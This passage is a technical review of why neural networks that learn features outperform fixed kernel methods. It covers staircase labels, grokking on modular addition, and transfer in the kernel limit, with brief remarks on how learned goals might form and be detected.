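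With 1,000 examples, the correlations of the other 49 bits differ from zero by only about 0.05 by chance, so the first bit's correlation of 1 stands out clearly. A kernel method can also learn something about x₁ from these examples, but that doesn't help it narrow down the triple. By Hsu's counting argument, applied to the last term alone, it still misses at least 94% of x₁x₂x₃, averaged over the possible triples.

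Abbe and colleagues turn the staircase into a general criterion. A label written as a sum of products of bits has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit to those before it. In their setting, a label without this property cannot be learned from on the order of d examples, but almost every label with it can. The exceptions are labels with certain symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. The setting is restrictive because the number of relevant bits stays fixed while d grows, and training uses each example only once. In their proof, the constant multiplying d also grows doubly exponentially with the number of relevant bits. The theorem therefore describes how the need for data grows with d, but is not suited to estimating how many examples a particular task requires.

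### One gradient step that discards 98 inputs

Real data mostly consist of numbers that vary continuously, such as brightness, and the relevant quantity may be a direction in the input space that mixes many of them. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, treat this case. Their inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions. A kernel method needs on the order of dᵖ examples. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they prove that about

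d²r + drᵖ

are enough. With 100 inputs, two relevant directions and degree 4, the first formula gives 100 million examples and the second 21,600, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

A label with these numbers is y = x₁x₂ + (x₁² − 1)(x₂² − 1). Damian and colleagues show that the first gradient step moves a hidden unit with incoming weights w in proportion to Hw, plus smaller terms. Here H is the table of the label's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. For this label the second term averages out, and H has a 1 where the first and second inputs meet and zeros everywhere else. So

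Hw = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0)

The step is large and includes a weight decay chosen to cancel the unit's initial weights exactly. After the step, the unit responds almost only to the two relevant inputs out of 100. The d² in the bound is the number of examples needed to distinguish Hw from the noise in the gradient.

From then on, the algorithm keeps the incoming weights fixed, draws new random biases and trains only the outgoing weights. This is again learning with fixed features, but in two dimensions instead of 100, so the whole advantage over the kernel comes from one step of feature learning. The same features can be used to learn a different polynomial of the same two directions by retraining only the outgoing weights. This takes on the order of rᵖ examples, regardless of d.

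Damian and colleagues checked this on a small problem with ten inputs, one relevant direction, and a label made up in equal parts of a quadratic and a degree-4 term. Their algorithm learned the whole label almost perfectly, even with 100 hidden units, while the linearized network learned only the quadratic half.

The proof requires every relevant direction to affect the quadratic part of the label, so that H responds to all of them. This provides a clue comparable to the first term of the staircase. Damian and colleagues construct labels that violate this condition and depend on a single direction, but that any network trained by gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples to learn, by a similar heuristic argument about averages. The algorithm also trains the two layers one after the other, which people don't do in practice.

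### How general the advantage is

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares the NTK with a trained network on a classification task with d inputs. One of the first two inputs is always zero and the other is +1 or −1. The label depends only on which of the two is nonzero, and the remaining inputs are random bits unrelated to it. The NTK needs on the order of d² examples to learn this task, while the best network under a small penalty on large weights needs on the order of d. Four hidden units can solve the task, one for each sign of each of the first two inputs. The result for the network assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the penalized loss, which it might not. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it in a reasonable number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks.

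*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider gap from earlier work, for labels that are the output of a single hidden unit. A network with one unit learns such a label from roughly d log d examples, while the corresponding kernel's error stays sizable even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d. Newer training methods do better than the 2022 bounds. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) considers labels that depend on one direction involving only k of the d inputs. As long as k is well below √d, a gradient-based method needs about kˢ examples, with only a logarithmic dependence on d, where s measures how hard the direction is to detect from the label.

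| Label | Inputs | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of k bits | random bits | about dᵏ/k! (Hsu) | about dᵏ⁻¹ at best (heuristic) |
| Three-step staircase | random bits | d³ | d (Abbe and colleagues) |
| Degree-p polynomial in r directions, all visible in H | Gaussian | dᵖ | d²r + drᵖ (Damian and colleagues) |
| Which of two inputs is nonzero | d − 2 irrelevant bits | d² | d, at the global minimum (Wei and colleagues) |

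Every row assumes a particular distribution of inputs, but Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves that the advantage can hold under any distribution. This matters because some correlations between bits might otherwise keep the gradient from singling out the relevant ones. The rules in this proof resemble an alarm for a building with m rooms. Each room has m² switches and its own list of required settings, and the alarm sounds if at least one room matches its list completely. After a single gradient step on the hidden layer, some units track how many switches in a room violate its list. Training the outgoing weights then combines these units into the rule.

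The time this takes grows roughly like an exponential of m^(2/3), whereas the number of fixed features that could represent all such rules grows like an exponential of m. The result compares running time with the number of features and doesn't cover how many examples are needed. Because of logarithmic factors, the advantage is proven only for very large m, and the gradient step needs carefully chosen noise. The result still answers the suspicion about convenient inputs, which was an open question until October 2026.

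For rules like the staircase, learning features reduces the number of examples a network needs as well as the number of units. Hsu's bound does not depend on width, so even a kernel with infinitely many random units needs on the order of d³ examples for the staircase, while a network that learns features needs on the order of d. This counts against another defense of kernel-like models, which is that learned features only save units. On that view, a narrow network has to learn a car detector because it has few units, while a wide enough one can assemble the equivalent from random units and generalize just as well. A wide network with frozen features can represent almost anything, but it may still need more examples to generalize as well as a network that learns features.

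### Why images are kinder to kernels

Around 2019, several groups replaced neural networks with kernels on standard datasets and lost little accuracy, which seems to conflict with the gaps in the table. Ghorbani and colleagues offer an explanation. The coarse structure of a photograph, its large patches of light and dark, accounts for most of the variation in its pixels and also largely determines its label. The inputs therefore vary most in the directions that matter for the label, so a kernel doesn't have to learn which directions those are.

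They made this precise for inputs with d dimensions, of which d₀ affect the label. The variance in these d₀ directions is r² times as large as in the others. A kernel method then behaves as if the number of inputs were

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and needs roughly d_eff² examples for a quadratic label, d_eff³ for a cubic one, and so on. Take 1,024 inputs with 16 relevant directions. If all directions vary equally, a quadratic label requires about a million examples. If the relevant ones have 64 times the variance, d_eff falls to 16 and about 256 examples are enough. The label is the same function of the same 16 directions in both cases. Only the inputs have changed.

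The explanation predicts that kernels will fall behind networks when this match breaks down. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, a network with one hidden layer, its linearized version and the infinitely wide kernel had similar accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test pictures, so that the coarse structure no longer dominated the variation. Accuracy fell for all the methods, but much faster for the kernel methods than for the network. Replacing the coarse structure with noise and leaving the fine detail alone had the same effect, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, which scans an image with small local filters.

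Even on unmodified photographs, a good network outperforms the kernel predictor. Damian and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Arora and colleagues in which the kernel predictor's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 20% lower than that of a deep network trained with the best regularization of the time. The lazy VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues fell behind by a similar amount, though its frozen features were only part of the reason.

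The size of the gap also depends on the amount of data. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on increasing numbers of examples and compared each network with its own NTK. On CIFAR-10, the test errors of a wide residual network and its kernel fell at a similar rate up to about 10,000 images. On a label with the merged-staircase property, which combined eight products of up to seven bits out of 30, the two errors diverged at around 1,000 examples, and beyond that the network's error was lower by orders of magnitude.

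A comparison on a few thousand photographs can therefore make the kernel look like an adequate theory of a network that would outperform it with more data. Larger comparisons take a lot of memory and computation, because the kernel's table of similarities has one entry for every pair of training images, which comes to a trillion entries for a million images.

Göring and colleagues attribute the kernel's good results on photographs to its match with the task. They measured how much of the label lies in the patterns the kernel learns fastest. This share was high for CIFAR-10 and low for the staircase label, which correctly predicted where the kernel would do well. Part of the match comes from the network's design. A convolutional network's kernel favors patterns spanning a few neighboring pixels, and such patterns are common in natural images. The engineers who chose that design built in some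 useful features before training. When the starting kernel suits the task this well, a network can generalize without changing its representations much.

### More feature learning does not mean better features

If learned features explain the advantage of networks, one might expect a network to generalize better the more its features change. Göring and colleagues tested this by training networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. A network can learn nothing from shuffled labels that carries over to new examples, so a measure of feature quality should differ clearly between the two cases.

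The usual measures of feature learning do not reliably distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on shuffled ones. One measure is how far the empirical kernel moves during training. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it moved about as far with shuffled labels as with correct ones. On the staircase label, the two cases differed once there was enough data, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference without a corresponding change in test error. Another measure is the smallest number of patterns in the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the network's output. This number was also similar for correct and shuffled labels.

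Göring and colleagues conclude that such measures capture the strength of feature learning but give little information about its quality, which they define as the kernel's test error minus the network's. One variant of the last-layer measure did follow the test error closely. It measures how well the main patterns in that layer account for the true label instead of the network's own output. However, computing it requires the true labels for new inputs, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

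Jiang and colleagues found that a network's kernel becomes more aligned with its training labels. *A Closer Look at NTK Alignment* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2025) connects a similar alignment to a sharp drop in how fast the loss falls in networks that reconstruct natural images. Both results show that practical networks leave the kernel limit, but they don't show that what the networks learn by doing so is useful beyond the training set, because a network that memorizes random labels also has to change.

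On the staircase, networks that learned features still had a far lower error than their own kernels. But the benefit of learning features can't be inferred from the amount of change.

### Which concepts a goal could refer to

How much frozen features limit learning depends on the concept that a goal refers to. Suppose a game shows a large bright coin that accounts for much of the variation between screens. With a moderate amount of data, a kernel trained from scratch could acquire the behavioral goal of reaching the coin. Now suppose the goal depends on whether the player holds the key that fits the nearest door, which only a few small details among thousands of pixels reveal. This case is closer to the example of three bits out of fifty. A kernel could still learn the behavior in principle, but it might take far more examples than any realistic training set contains.

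With too little data, a kernel method would probably still learn something. In the experiment of Damian and colleagues, the linearized network learned only the simple half of the label. A kernel-limit agent might likewise act on whatever coarse property of the screen correlates with reward, and ignore the concept its designers intended. Ordinary networks also learn coarse properties first, but they can then use these as steps toward the finer concept, as in the staircase. For concepts of this kind, the kernel limit can be wrong even about behavior, so it can't be defended on the grounds that one only needs to predict behavior.

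The staircase also suggests that an ordinary network can acquire a complicated concept much more easily if each part of the concept helps with the task on its own. For example, holding any key might earn a little reward, and holding the right key more. If only the complete combination earns reward, the task resembles a parity, and an ordinary network trained by gradient descent may also need a great deal of data. If it does learn the task, it may do so suddenly, after a long period in which the relevant features grow without visibly affecting behavior. Networks that learn modular addition show a similar delay.

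These examples are extrapolations from small mathematical tasks, and nobody has counted how many concepts in a real environment resemble a parity, a staircase or a bright coin. Looking inside a network may not show whether it has learned such a concept. Göring and colleagues found that memorizing noise can change a network's representations as much as learning the intended concept does, so a large change during training does not mean that the network has learned it. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the particular variable, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze.

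## How a network learns modular addition after memorizing it

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock. With p = 29, the sum of 20 and 15 is 6, because counting starts again at 0 after 28. Researchers know which algorithm trained networks use for this task, so they can check when its parts appear during training. In most other tasks, they can detect changes in hidden representations but don't know what the new representations are for.

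### Grokking and the clock algorithm

With p = 29 there are only 29 × 29 = 841 pairs of numbers. An experimenter trains a network on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Each number enters the network as a list of 29 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks can get every training pair right while failing on the test pairs, and then, after much more training, get the test pairs right as well. This late jump in test accuracy is called grokking.

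*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer does modular addition after its test accuracy jumps. The network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotating. Removing individual rotation frequencies from the network confirmed that it relies on them.

The algorithm is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) give the position of a on a circle that the numbers 0 to p − 1 go around k times. Some hidden units add the waves for the two inputs and square the result. The square contains the product of the two waves, and by a standard identity

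2 cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) = cos(2πk(a + b)/p) + cos(2πk(a − b)/p)

so squaring produces a wave in the sum a + b, and one in the difference as a by-product. The output for each candidate answer q then adds up cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p) over all frequencies, while the remaining terms cancel across units. With p = 29 there are 14 distinct frequencies. At the right answer every cosine equals 1 and the total is 14. At every wrong answer the total is −0.5.

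Transformers use fewer frequencies. One with p = 29 used only k = 1 and k = 12. If both frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.38, a gap still large enough to tell them apart.

Nanda and colleagues also found that this circuit grows gradually, as the features for sparse parities do. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation, and cleanup, in which the network loses its memorizing components. Accuracy jumps only at the end of this process.

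### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

According to Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a network memorizes first because it starts out in lazy training and fits the training set with its initial features. It later leaves this regime and learns features that generalize.

They worked the idea out on a simpler task than addition. The inputs are D random numbers, and the label is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction, so it has no linear part. Each hidden unit computes h + (ε/2)h², where h is its weighted input and ε is small. The initial kernel then has eigenvalue 1/D for linear patterns and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, the network initially learns linear patterns 200 times as fast as quadratic ones. It therefore begins by fitting the training labels with a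 linear function, which lowers the training loss and raises the test loss. The test loss falls only once the hidden units' weights have turned toward that hidden direction.

If this is right, the multiplier α on the network's output, which sets how lazy training is, should control grokking, and it did. A larger α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small enough α removed it. Kumar and colleagues found the same on modular addition with 100 hidden units, on handwritten digits, and on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, where grokking vanished at α = 0.15.

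The network with 100 hidden units grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weights grew. This conflicts with earlier explanations that attributed grokking to weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied the task instead of the network, using patterns from the initial kernel as labels. When the label was the pattern the kernel learns fastest, the network generalized at once. With the 70th pattern it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized from the data it had. So grokking needs a task poorly suited to the initial kernel and enough data for the network to find better features.

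### Why the initial kernel fails at addition

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that modular addition is such a task. Suppose we shuffle the labels of the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers in the addition table, each in a different way. Because of how the inputs are encoded, a randomly initialized network learns the shuffled table as well as the real one. Its kernel would therefore have to work equally well for every shuffled table, but the training examples limit the dimension of the space its predictions lie in, much as they do for sparse parities.

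A kernel method with this symmetry therefore needs some constant fraction of all p² pairs. Below that fraction, its expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. Gradient descent on the full network has the same symmetry, so the obstacle is the combination of symmetry and fixed features. Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that networks that separate the training answers by a wide margin, relative to their largest weight, generalize from about p^(5/3) pairs. For p = 113, that is roughly 2,600 of 12,769 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the fraction of pairs needed shrinks as p grows.

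The theorem does not give the size of the constant fraction, and it bounds only the squared error, which can be large even when the highest-scoring answer is correct. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on classification errors as an open problem.

The kernel nevertheless does badly in practice, as the test pair 3 + 4 shows. Averaged over random starting weights, the kernel's similarity between two pairs depends only on whether they share their first number, their second number or both. The training pairs most similar to 3 + 4 are therefore those that share one number with it, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 4. None of them has the answer 7, because changing only one number changes the sum. The most similar examples all favor wrong answers, so the kernel tends to rank the right one near the bottom. This may be why networks often score close to 0% on test pairs before they grok, although random guessing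 would score about 3% for p = 29.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tracked the empirical kernel of real networks during training. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed a great deal. Starting from much smaller weights, which forces a network out of lazy training early, removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training.

### What work since 2025 confirmed and disputed

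These results date from 2024 or earlier, and some later theory supports them. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads toward the rich one. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar and Beaglehole (2025) report grokking on modular arithmetic in a method that adapts its features to the task but is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent.

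A delay alone, however, is not evidence that features are changing. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features and weight decay. In this setting, the random starting weights cause errors on new inputs that the training data can't correct, and weight decay slowly removes these errors. According to the paper, nobody has yet rigorously proved a case of grokking caused by a shift from lazy to rich training. The case for feature learning in modular addition therefore rests on the lower bound and direct measurements of the features.

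The evidence from transformers is weaker than it first looked. When Kumar and colleagues changed α, they divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early steps comparable. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that this works for plain gradient descent with squared loss. The transformer uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its own steps, so dividing by α² changes the actual step size and the weight decay. At α = 0.15 it multiplies the learning rate by 44, which alone speeds up generalization. When Singh and colleagues used the same learning rate for every α, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. This objection doesn't affect the experiments with plain gradient descent.

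Singh and colleagues also saw the transformer's features change throughout training. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how easily the activations in the last hidden layer separate by correct answer, for several tasks including modular addition. On test data, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. Features therefore improve before the jump in accuracy, but at least half of the improvement comes after it begins. Chou and colleagues also conclude that the example with handwritten digits is an artifact of unusual training settings, which at first made the network's representations worse.

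The features can even be good enough to solve unseen pairs before the network uses them to do so. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with p = 31 and regularly fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only training pairs. This separate layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. During the training period they examined, all the networks got every training pair right and each network's training loss varied by less than 8%, so someone watching only those two measures would not have noticed the hidden layer changing.

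### Two groups of 56 directions

Recomputing the kernel during training can show which features a network has acquired. Lin (2025) did this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* for a network with 512 hidden units that square their input, trained on 70% of the pairs for p = 29. Test accuracy jumped from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

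Lin then decomposed the empirical kernel into its eigendirections, each a pattern that assigns a number to every pair. In the fully trained network, the eigenvalues drop sharply after the 56th direction and again after the 112th. These drops match the algorithm, which uses a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, giving 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b. Two of these groups contain 56 waves, and all four contain 112.

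Lin tested the match by measuring the overlap between each group of directions and each family of waves, where 28 is a perfect score. The first group scored 27.54 with the waves in a single input, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in the sum. Random directions scored about 1.8. Networks with p = 19, 23 and 31 showed the same two drops, at the positions expected from the number of waves.

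The first group is already present at initialization. The second group's overlap with the waves in the sum starts small and rises smoothly until the end of the jump in test accuracy, fastest near the start of that jump.

A May 2026 revision extends the analysis to a one-layer transformer, which used the frequencies 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer's parameters. For the output layer, this kernel is the table of inner products between the network's final hidden activations, so a change in it is feature learning in the most direct sense. The match between its top five directions and the waves in the sum scored 3.97 out of 4, and it also rose fastest around the onset of grokking. In four further runs, the networks that had generalized better also matched better. Networks with test accuracies of 100%, 97%, 92% and 67% had matches of about 98%, 80%, 71% and 55% of the maximum,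 respectively.

The revision also covers Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model. Directions of its kernel picked out parts of speech, such as verbs and nouns, better than the main directions of its activations did. All of these results are correlations, because Lin did not test whether changing a network along these directions would change its output.

### How much was there before training

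Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialization. If so, part of the algorithm would already be present in the randomly initialized network, and the kernel limit would capture more than it seems to.

The kernel provides very little ready-made structure. The 28 waves in a can be combined into any pattern that depends on a alone, apart from a constant, including "Is a equal to 5?" or an arbitrary list of 29 values. So the first group shows only that the kernel treats a and b as separate numbers, which follows from how the experimenter encoded them. The group does not favor waves over other ways of describing a number, and it contains no information about the order of the numbers.

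Counting patterns shows what is missing. There are 841 independent patterns over the 841 pairs, and one of them is a constant. The rest divide as follows, with the initial kernel averaged over random starting weights:

| What the pattern depends on | Number of patterns | Kernel at initialization | Kernel after grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone or b alone | 56 | favored | first group |
| a + b alone or a − b alone | 56 | not favored | second group |
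| other combinations of a and b | 728 | not favored | below both groups |

The symmetry that Mohamadi and colleagues used forces the initial kernel to give the same eigenvalue to all 784 patterns in the last two rows. In a sense the random network contains the sum, but only as 28 of these equally weighted patterns. Training has to single out those 28, and a constant kernel can't do that.

Fixed features are enough if someone else picks out the right ones. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) gave a linear method a fixed set of waves in a and b and trained it on subtraction modulo 97. With 1,089 waves, including the one for the difference, it got every test pair right, without a grokking delay. With 4,225 waves, which also included the right one, test accuracy never exceeded about 19%. Having the right feature is therefore not enough if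 there are too many irrelevant ones.

Random starting weights may still influence which version of the algorithm a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the waves as emerging through a lottery, in which a unit's starting weights help determine which frequency it ends up with. But training still has to strengthen that frequency in each unit.

### An algorithm for addition is not a goal

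A network that does modular addition has no goal in either sense. It gives one answer to each input and doesn't steer toward any outcome, and it has nothing like the activation that redirected the maze network.

Only the part of the argument about representations carries over to goals. A trained network demonstrably uses the sum of its two inputs, a variable that the initial kernel doesn't favor and that becomes prominent only as the hidden units change. A represented goal that was equally inconspicuous in the random network would have to form in a similar way, and a theory with a constant kernel would leave this out.

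Real goals may be easier to detect than the structure of modular addition. The encoding of the numbers hides every relation between them, so the initial kernel has no structure to use. A large bright coin on a screen, by contrast, would stand out even in the kernel of a random network. The long delay is also partly a result of the experimental setup. Chou and colleagues note that clear cases of grokking rarely arise in ordinary training, and that researchers usually induce them with too little data or unusual settings.

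The delay suggests that a new goal could be hard to detect early. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, the hidden layer could support correct answers on new pairs thousands of updates before the network gave them. If a goal formed in the same way, tests of behavior could miss it during that time, and researchers would have to examine the hidden activations to find it. To do that with a separate output layer, they would need to know which goal to look for, just as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan knew that the answer was a + b.

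## Why pretraining teaches so little in the kernel limit, shown on word embeddings

Developers train today's models in stages. Pretraining, for example on predicting text, gives a model most of its knowledge, and later training gives it its dispositions. A goal acquired in later training can then refer to concepts learned in pretraining. This hardly works in the kernel limit, because pretraining changes neither the hidden units nor the kernel. Yang and Hu derived the consequences for a second round of training and tested them on two standard tasks.

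### Word embeddings that stay random

Word2Vec, an early method for pretraining on text, gives each word an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts should end up with similar embeddings. In the version that Yang and Hu used, a network receives the average of the words around a gap in a sentence and scores one candidate word for the gap. The candidate is the missing word about one time in 21 and a random word otherwise. The network has one hidden layer without a nonlinearity, and a word's embedding is the hidden layer's activations when that word is the only input.

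They then tested the embeddings on analogies. To find the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman", they took the embedding of "man", subtracted that of "woman" and added that of "queen". The word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result is the answer, and it should be "king". They used two training texts. The smaller was the first 100 million characters of a cleaned-up 2006 copy of Wikipedia, with 71,291 distinct words, and the larger had 142,276 distinct words.

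| Network | Correct analogies, smaller text | Correct analogies, larger text |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hidden units | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 hidden units | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Infinite width, feature learning | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Infinite width, kernel limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The finite networks used the scaling that allows feature learning, and wider ones scored closer to the infinite network. Yang and Hu could compute the infinite network exactly because its hidden layer is linear. It trains like a finite network with two hidden units per vocabulary word and particular, nonrandom initial weights.

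The zeros come from a calculation. Before training, each word has its own random embedding, with n entries of size around 1. The inner product of two such embeddings is a sum of n terms with random signs, so its size is about √n. In the kernel limit, training changes each entry by only about 1/√n, which changes the inner product of two words by about 1 at any width. With a million hidden units, the random part of the inner product is around 1,000 and the learned part around 1. The word with the largest inner product is therefore effectively random, and the network answers correctly about once in 71,000 questions.

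Under the scaling that allows feature learning, each entry changes by an amount of order one. If two words occur in similar contexts, their entries change in the same direction, and the learned part of their inner product grows to around n. With a million units, the learned part is about a thousand times as large as the random part.

The score of zero understates what the network learns in the kernel limit, because the analogy test examines only the hidden layer. The network still learns to predict which words fit which contexts. In the kernel limit, it is equivalent to a network without a hidden layer, in which each context word directly makes each candidate word more or less likely. These effects contain a good deal of information about how people use words, but none of it reaches the embeddings.

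### Recognizing a character from one example

The second task is a fairer test of the kernel limit because the network keeps its output layer. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. The network gets one drawing of each of five characters and must identify which of the five a new drawing shows. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

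Yang and Hu pretrained the networks on many such five-character problems, using a method called MAML. It searches for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps on five drawings are enough to solve a new problem.

| Network | Accuracy on new characters |
|---|---|
| Kernel limit, linear hidden layer | 41.7% |
| Kernel limit, ReLU hidden layer | 47.8% |
| 8 linear hidden units, feature learning | 64.5% |
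| Infinite width, linear, feature learning | 66.4% |

Adding a nonlinearity raised the kernel limit's accuracy by 6 points, while letting a linear network learn features raised its accuracy by 25. A network with eight hidden units did much better than an infinitely wide one whose hidden units stay frozen. Further pretraining rarely helped the kernels, which almost always did best after the first of five rounds of 3,200 practice problems each.

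The 47.8% includes any accuracy the fixed kernel can get from five drawings without pretraining, so pretraining contributes less than the full gain over 20%. The feature-learning networks are linear and have only one hidden layer. For nonlinear networks, the computation needed to find the infinite-width limit exactly grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so Yang and Hu could follow nonlinear networks for only a few steps.

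### Why no limit lies in between

Yang and Hu proved that every infinite-width limit in their family of scalings either learns features or follows a fixed kernel. So no limit in that family is almost as easy to solve as the kernel limit while transferring slightly more from pretraining.

The weights and the learning rate each scale as powers of the width n. The exponents combine into a single number r, and training changes the activations of the last hidden layer by about n^(−r). If r is negative, the activations grow without bound as the network widens. If r is zero, they change by order one, which is feature learning. If r is positive, the change vanishes in the limit. The usual kernel scaling has r = 1/2.

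For every positive r, the linear approximation of the network becomes exact in the limit, so training follows a fixed kernel. For r = 0, training can't follow a fixed kernel. A kernel method changes its outputs in proportion to the current error, and this proportionality fails when the hidden units move a finite distance along a curved σ. Yang and Hu prove that it fails after a single gradient step in fully connected networks where σ is tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU. The curvature matters because a linear network that trains only its first layer can learn features while following a fixed kernel.

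Yang and Hu's theorem also shows that, within this family, any limit that learns features changes the similarities between inputs as well as the hidden activations. This matters because a new output layer would gain nothing if the activations changed but all the similarities stayed the same, as would happen if the activations were all rotated together.

The division is less sharp for real networks, which have finite width. With r = 0.01, the infinite-width limit is a kernel method, but n^(−r) is still 0.87 at a width of a million, so the network's features would change almost as much as with r = 0.

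In the kernel limit, each training step depends only on the network's current outputs, the labels and the fixed kernel. Pretraining can therefore affect later learning only through the outputs it leaves behind, and two networks with the same outputs will respond identically to all further training, whatever happened to them before. This is not true when features can change. Yang and Hu give the example of two ReLU networks that both output zero on every input. One is freshly initialized and learns normally, while the other can't learn anything because earlier training has permanently switched off every hidden unit.

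### A new output layer starts from nothing

A common way to reuse a pretrained network is to replace its output layer with a new one that has random weights, then train on the new task. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit this gives the same predictions as if the network had never been pretrained. This holds whether one trains only the new layer or the whole network, and whether the replacement is a single layer or a deep network.

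If only the new layer is trained, pretraining makes no difference, because the result depends only on the similarities between inputs in the last hidden layer, which pretraining has not changed. It is more surprising that pretraining teaches so little when the whole network continues to train, because pretraining did move the hidden units slightly, and this was enough to teach the network its first task.

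The units' movements add up only through the old output layer. Each unit moved in proportion to its old outgoing weight aᵢ, so its effect on the old output contains aᵢ², and the n effects add up to about 1. A new output has its own random weights bᵢ, so the effects on it contain aᵢbᵢ, which have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1/√n. With a million units, the same movements shift the old output by about 1 and the new one by about 0.001.

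The same cancellation occurs between the outputs of a network that has several from the beginning. The kernel value between two different outputs contains the products aᵢbᵢ in place of aᵢ², so it vanishes as the network widens. In the limit, a training step on one output leaves the others unchanged, even though they share the same hidden units. The Word2Vec network has one output per candidate word, so in the kernel limit it learns to predict "king" and "queen" as if these were unrelated tasks.

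### An old output layer only shifts the starting point

If the network keeps its output layer, pretraining does leave something behind, namely the function it has learned. Take one new training example x′ with label y and a test point x, and let the kernel value of x′ with itself be 1. The prediction formula for a network whose initial output is not zero then gives

f(x) = f_old(x) + K(x, x′) × (y − f_old(x′))

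Suppose the old function gives 1 at both the training point and the test point, and the kernel value between them is 0.5. If the new training label is −1, the prediction at the test point is 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0. A network without pretraining, starting from zero, would predict −0.5. If the test point's correct label is also −1, pretraining makes the prediction worse. If both labels are +1, pretraining helps, because the pretrained network predicts 1 and the untrained one only 0.5.

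In both cases pretraining adds 0.5 to the prediction. This is the old function's value at the test point, 1, minus the 0.5 that the kernel would have predicted there from the old function's value at x′, so it doesn't depend on the new label. With more examples, pretraining still adds whatever part of the old function the kernel can't reconstruct from the old function's values at the new training inputs. This part usually shrinks as the new examples cover the inputs more densely.

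Learned features help in a different way. Suppose pretraining has taught a network with adaptable features that the two points belong together, which raises the similarity between them from 0.5 to 0.9. We then attach a new output that starts at zero:

| New label at both points | No pretraining | Pretrained in the kernel limit, old output | Pretrained with learned features, new output |
|---|---|---|---|
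| +1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |

The learned similarity helps with either label, because the new task can use the same feature with a positive or a negative weight. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) derives a similar result for a linear network with one hidden layer and unlimited pretraining data. If the network learned features in pretraining and the two tasks are correlated, retraining only the output layer always gives better performance on the second task than starting from random features. With limited pretraining data, the network can lose this advantage. Extremely strong feature learning collapses the kernel onto a few directions, and if there was too little data to find the right ones, performance on the second task suffers severely.

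### Is a better starting point transfer?

In 2021, a forum author called interstice presented Yang and Hu's results to alignment researchers and concluded that kernel models can't do transfer learning at all. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that this did not follow from a constant kernel. Pretraining can put the network closer to a solution, so it gets there sooner. And when many solutions fit the new data, the starting point influences which one training reaches.

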